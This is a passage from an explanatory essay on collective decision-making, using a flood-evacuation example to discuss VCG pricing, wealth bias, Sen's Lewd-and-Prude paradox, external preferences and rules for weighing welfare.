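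Otherwise, removing the incentive to lie can reduce the benefit to the group. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to show that, with *k* people, any training method that never rewards lying can do *k* times worse than the best possible result. Ten people could get only a tenth of the benefit they could have had. They also propose a median-based method that nearly removes the incentive to lie, but only under extra assumptions about the choices available.

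### A charge that makes honesty pay

Economists found another solution, which is to charge people for their influence. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace it to an auction that William Vickrey described in 1961, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay, so nobody can do better than to bid what the item is worth to them. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later extended the idea to collective decisions. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays for any loss their participation causes everyone else.

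In the flood case, the resident would pay $30,000 if he stayed and nothing if he left. He tells the ruler how much he would gain by staying, and the ruler lets him stay if the figure is above $30,000.

| His true gain from staying | Result if he claims less than $30,000 and moves | Result if he claims more than $30,000 and stays |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| $45,000 | $0 | $15,000 |

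If his true gain is $20,000, exaggerating would let him keep his home, but he would pay more than staying is worth to him. If his true gain is $45,000, honesty lets him stay and leaves him $15,000 better off. Either way he does best by telling the truth, so the ruler doesn't have to judge whether he is sincere.

The crew also need a reason to state their claims honestly. If they act as one party, and the resident has to leave because of the figure they report, they pay the $20,000 that he loses. The ruler cannot give the resident's $30,000 to the crew, because they would then have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

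Lalley and Weyl's *Quadratic Voting* describes Vickrey's project as trying to get good results without a benevolent and omniscient planner. If the ruler were such a planner, it could see that the resident's gain was $20,000 and ignore his claim of $60,000. But then his word about his own gain would no longer be final. A ruler that wants to consider how strongly people feel has to check what they say, charge them for it, or accept some lies.

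### What money leaves out

The charge gives people a reason to report truthfully what they would pay, but that amount depends on their wealth. Suppose two residents care equally about staying in their homes, but a dollar matters five times as much to the poorer one. If the poorer resident would pay up to $20,000 to stay, the richer one would pay up to $100,000. Letting either stay would cost others $30,000, so the richer resident pays that charge and stays, while the poorer one has to leave.

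In *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods*, Pivato (2011) argues that the charge works well when only money is at stake, as when businesses decide which roads to build, but not when people's values conflict. The top tenth of Americans earned nearly half of all income in 2007, so if bids were roughly proportional to income, that tenth could effectively control the outcome. Nobody knows how to measure what a dollar is worth to each person, either. Someone might offer a lot because they are rich, because they care little for possessions, or because they feel strongly about the issue.

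Pivato's remedy is to group voters by wealth and adjust the fees over many referendums until every group has the same average influence. This assumes that rich and poor feel equally strongly about politics on average. It also needs a long series of votes, so it would do little for one man appealing against one order.

People may be willing to pay more than they can afford. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, recalls advising a bidder who valued a licence to use part of the radio spectrum at $85 million but could raise only $65 million. The seller could not have told from the bidding that the licence was worth more than $65 million to the bidder. Similarly, a pensioner bidding for her own home might have to stop at the amount of her savings, even if she valued the home more highly.

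Other people will refuse to name a price. The woman whose husband is buried in the churchyard may think it wrong to put a sum on leaving him. The ruler would ignore her if it recorded her refusal as zero, but would let her impose any burden on the crew if it recorded an unlimited sum. Tideman (1983), in *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, tried the charge in groups of 10 to 60 people. Many liked being able to show how much they cared, but others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote. The results differed from majority rule in only about a tenth of cases.

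People can also cheat together. Suppose each of six crew members would really pay $2,500 to avoid the rescue. The total is $15,000, so the resident should stay. If each claims $10,000 instead, the total is $60,000 and he has to leave. Any five of these claims total $50,000, which is still enough to make him leave, so no single claim changed the outcome and nobody pays. Rothkopf warns of such conspiracies and of bidders who pose as several people.

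He also worries about whoever runs the process. An auctioneer can invent a bid just below the winner's to raise the price, and the ruler could do something similar by overstating the cost of a rescue. A resident who would gain $45,000 by staying will pay $30,000 to stay, but will leave if the ruler says the cost is $50,000. A well-meaning ruler might be tempted to exaggerate the cost to keep the resident safe, which is a reason to have someone else check the estimate.

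### Two readers and one book

A society could avoid much of this bargaining by giving each person the final say over private matters, such as which side of the bed to sleep on. But the economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that even a little of this freedom can conflict with what everyone prefers.

His example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy it even more if he could make Prude read it. Prude wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it.

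| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

If Lewd has the final say over his own reading, Lewd reading the book ranks above nobody reading it. If Prude has the final say over his own reading, nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. These rankings form a cycle, so any outcome the ruler picks will either override one man's private choice or be one that both men like less than another option.

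Sen's theorem generalises this by showing that no method of ranking outcomes can at once handle every possible set of preferences, avoid such circles, respect unanimous preferences, and give each of at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (List 2004) shows that Pettit's idea of freedom as the absence of uncontrolled power faces a version of the same problem.

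The ruler's formula would avoid the circle, but it would override Prude's choice about what he reads. Suppose each man scores his first choice at 100, his second at 60 and his last at 0, and the ruler weights them equally. Prude reading the book scores 160, nobody reading it scores 100, and Lewd reading it scores 60. The ruler would therefore make Prude read the book, largely because Lewd wants him to.

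Some replies to Sen focus on the men's meddlesome preferences. If each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude would not, and neither would object. A theory that allows only tolerant preferences therefore avoids the conflict. But villagers do have views about how their neighbours live, so the ruler would need a reason to disregard those views.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics say Sen misdescribes rights. On one natural alternative, Lewd's right only leaves him free to pick up the book, as Prude is free to leave it alone, and doesn't determine any part of society's ranking. If both do as they like, Lewd reads it. Both would have preferred Prude to read it, but neither was forced to do anything, and nobody has to produce a consistent ranking of the outcomes.

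The two could also agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a passage that calls this their joint first preference, but that is wrong, because Prude would rather nobody read it. Once Lewd has promised not to read it, Prude has a reason to stop reading, so somebody would have to make him finish. Still, if a right includes the freedom to bargain it away, the men can reach this outcome, which they both prefer to Lewd reading the book, without the ruler imposing it. The ruler can't impose the deal on the grounds that they would have agreed to it, because Prude hasn't actually consented.

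### Which decisions are private

Prude dislikes what Lewd reads, and the crew don't want to have to cross a flooded river. Both lose something because of another person's choice, but few people would give the two losses the same weight. Suppose fifty villagers would each pay $1,000 to see the resident leave, purely because they think staying is foolish. Their combined $50,000 is more than the $20,000 that staying is worth to him. If the ruler counts the villagers' $50,000, the resident loses his home because his neighbours disapprove of his choice.

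Mill denied that taking offence at someone's opinion is on a par with that person's own attachment to it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later called preferences about what other people should have or do "external", and argued that counting them can undermine equal treatment. A rough test is whether people would still suffer the loss if they had no view about how the resident ought to live. The crew would still be in danger, but the fifty villagers would lose nothing.

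The test helps less when the concern comes from love. The resident's daughter may lie awake in fear whenever it rains, without disapproving of anything. But if the ruler counts her fear in full, a man whose family adores him will have less freedom than a man nobody would miss. It seems better for the ruler to make sure the resident knows about her fear, and let him weigh it when he decides, than to count it as a reason for an order.

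People may also disguise disapproval as concern about harm to others. The fifty villagers could say they were worried about the rescue crew. The ruler might ask whether they would also object to a mountaineer whose rescue put the crew in as much danger. If they wouldn't, the danger is probably not what bothers them.

The resident can make his choice more private by reducing its cost to others. He could sign a statement telling the crew not to come for him. If they would certainly obey it, the $30,000 cost falls to zero and his staying endangers nobody else. If there is an even chance that they would come anyway, the expected cost is $15,000, and he can stay with $5,000 to spare. But a man on a roof in rising water may beg for the boat, and the ruler would then have to choose between the man's earlier decision and his later one.

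Every choice about where to live puts other people at some risk, as does driving to the shops. If any risk to others were enough to override a person's choice, nobody could decide anything for themselves, so people have to agree how much risk each person may impose without asking. Below that limit, the resident can have the final say even if the expected harms of his choice outweigh the benefits. Setting the limit means weighing personal freedom against the safety of others, and citizens should make that judgment together.

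### Whether a superior reasoner could win on weights

Some objections to how interests are weighed rest on mistakes. The resident may think the crew's work is safer than it is. He may also be inconsistent, if he now says that a home outweighs a stranger's danger but said the opposite when he was in the crew. A superior reasoner would find such errors easily. Correcting them might not change the verdict, since the resident could become consistent by revising his earlier view.

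Comparing people's gains is harder. If each person's welfare is measured on a scale from their least preferred life to their most preferred one, a man content with cheap food and a man content only with caviar can both reach the top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it isn't obviously fair to treat them as equally well off. The ruler can't settle whether to make allowances for expensive tastes by learning more about either man's mind.

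Even with a perfect common scale for welfare, we would still have to choose a rule for weighing one person's welfare against another's. Suppose the resident's welfare is 70 if he stays and 50 if he moves. A single well-off rescuer's welfare is 170 if the resident stays and 200 if he moves.

| Rule | Stay | Move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up welfare | 240 | 250 | He moves |
| Add up the square roots of welfare, which favours the worse off | 21.4 | 21.2 | He stays |
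| Look only at the worst-off person | 70 | 50 | He stays |

The ruler and the resident could agree on every number in the first two columns and still disagree about which row to use.

Mathematics can narrow the choice of rule. In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved that, if we can compare both people's levels of welfare and the amounts they gain or lose, only two kinds of rule meet certain conditions that many people find reasonable. One kind adds up welfare, except perhaps in ties, and the other gives absolute priority to the worst off. The conditions include treating everyone alike and ignoring people who are indifferent between all the options. A ruler could use this result to refute anyone who accepted the conditions but wanted some other rule, but not to choose between the two kinds that remain. And someone who prefers adding up the square roots of people's welfare can reply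 that their rule needs a meaningful zero point for welfare, which the theorem leaves out.

A superior reasoner can win part of the argument about weights, and perhaps all of it if there is a true answer that reasoning can reach. If no such answer exists, the resident is no better placed than the ruler to set the weights. When he gave the figure of 50, he was describing his own mind, but a weight of 1.5 is a claim about how he and the crew should live together, and each crew member has an equal right to reject it.

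One way to investigate is to have people choose the weights before they know whether they will be residents or rescuers. Harsanyi and Rawls both used this idea as a thought experiment, but Harsanyi thought people would add up welfare, while Rawls thought they would protect the worst off. Researchers could try it with real stakes, first making sure that everyone agreed on the facts and then letting several independently built AI systems argue for different weights in a random order.

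If people who started far apart ended close together, whichever system spoke first, and still agreed months later, their agreement would be good evidence that better reasoning can settle such disputes. A bias they all shared could produce the same agreement, though. If they remained divided, the village would need a vote or a standing rule, and the ruler could not claim to have won the argument. They could settle the resident's case without agreeing on an exact weight. If half of them chose 1 and half chose 1.3, he would have to move under both weights, because he can stay only if the weight is above 1.5.
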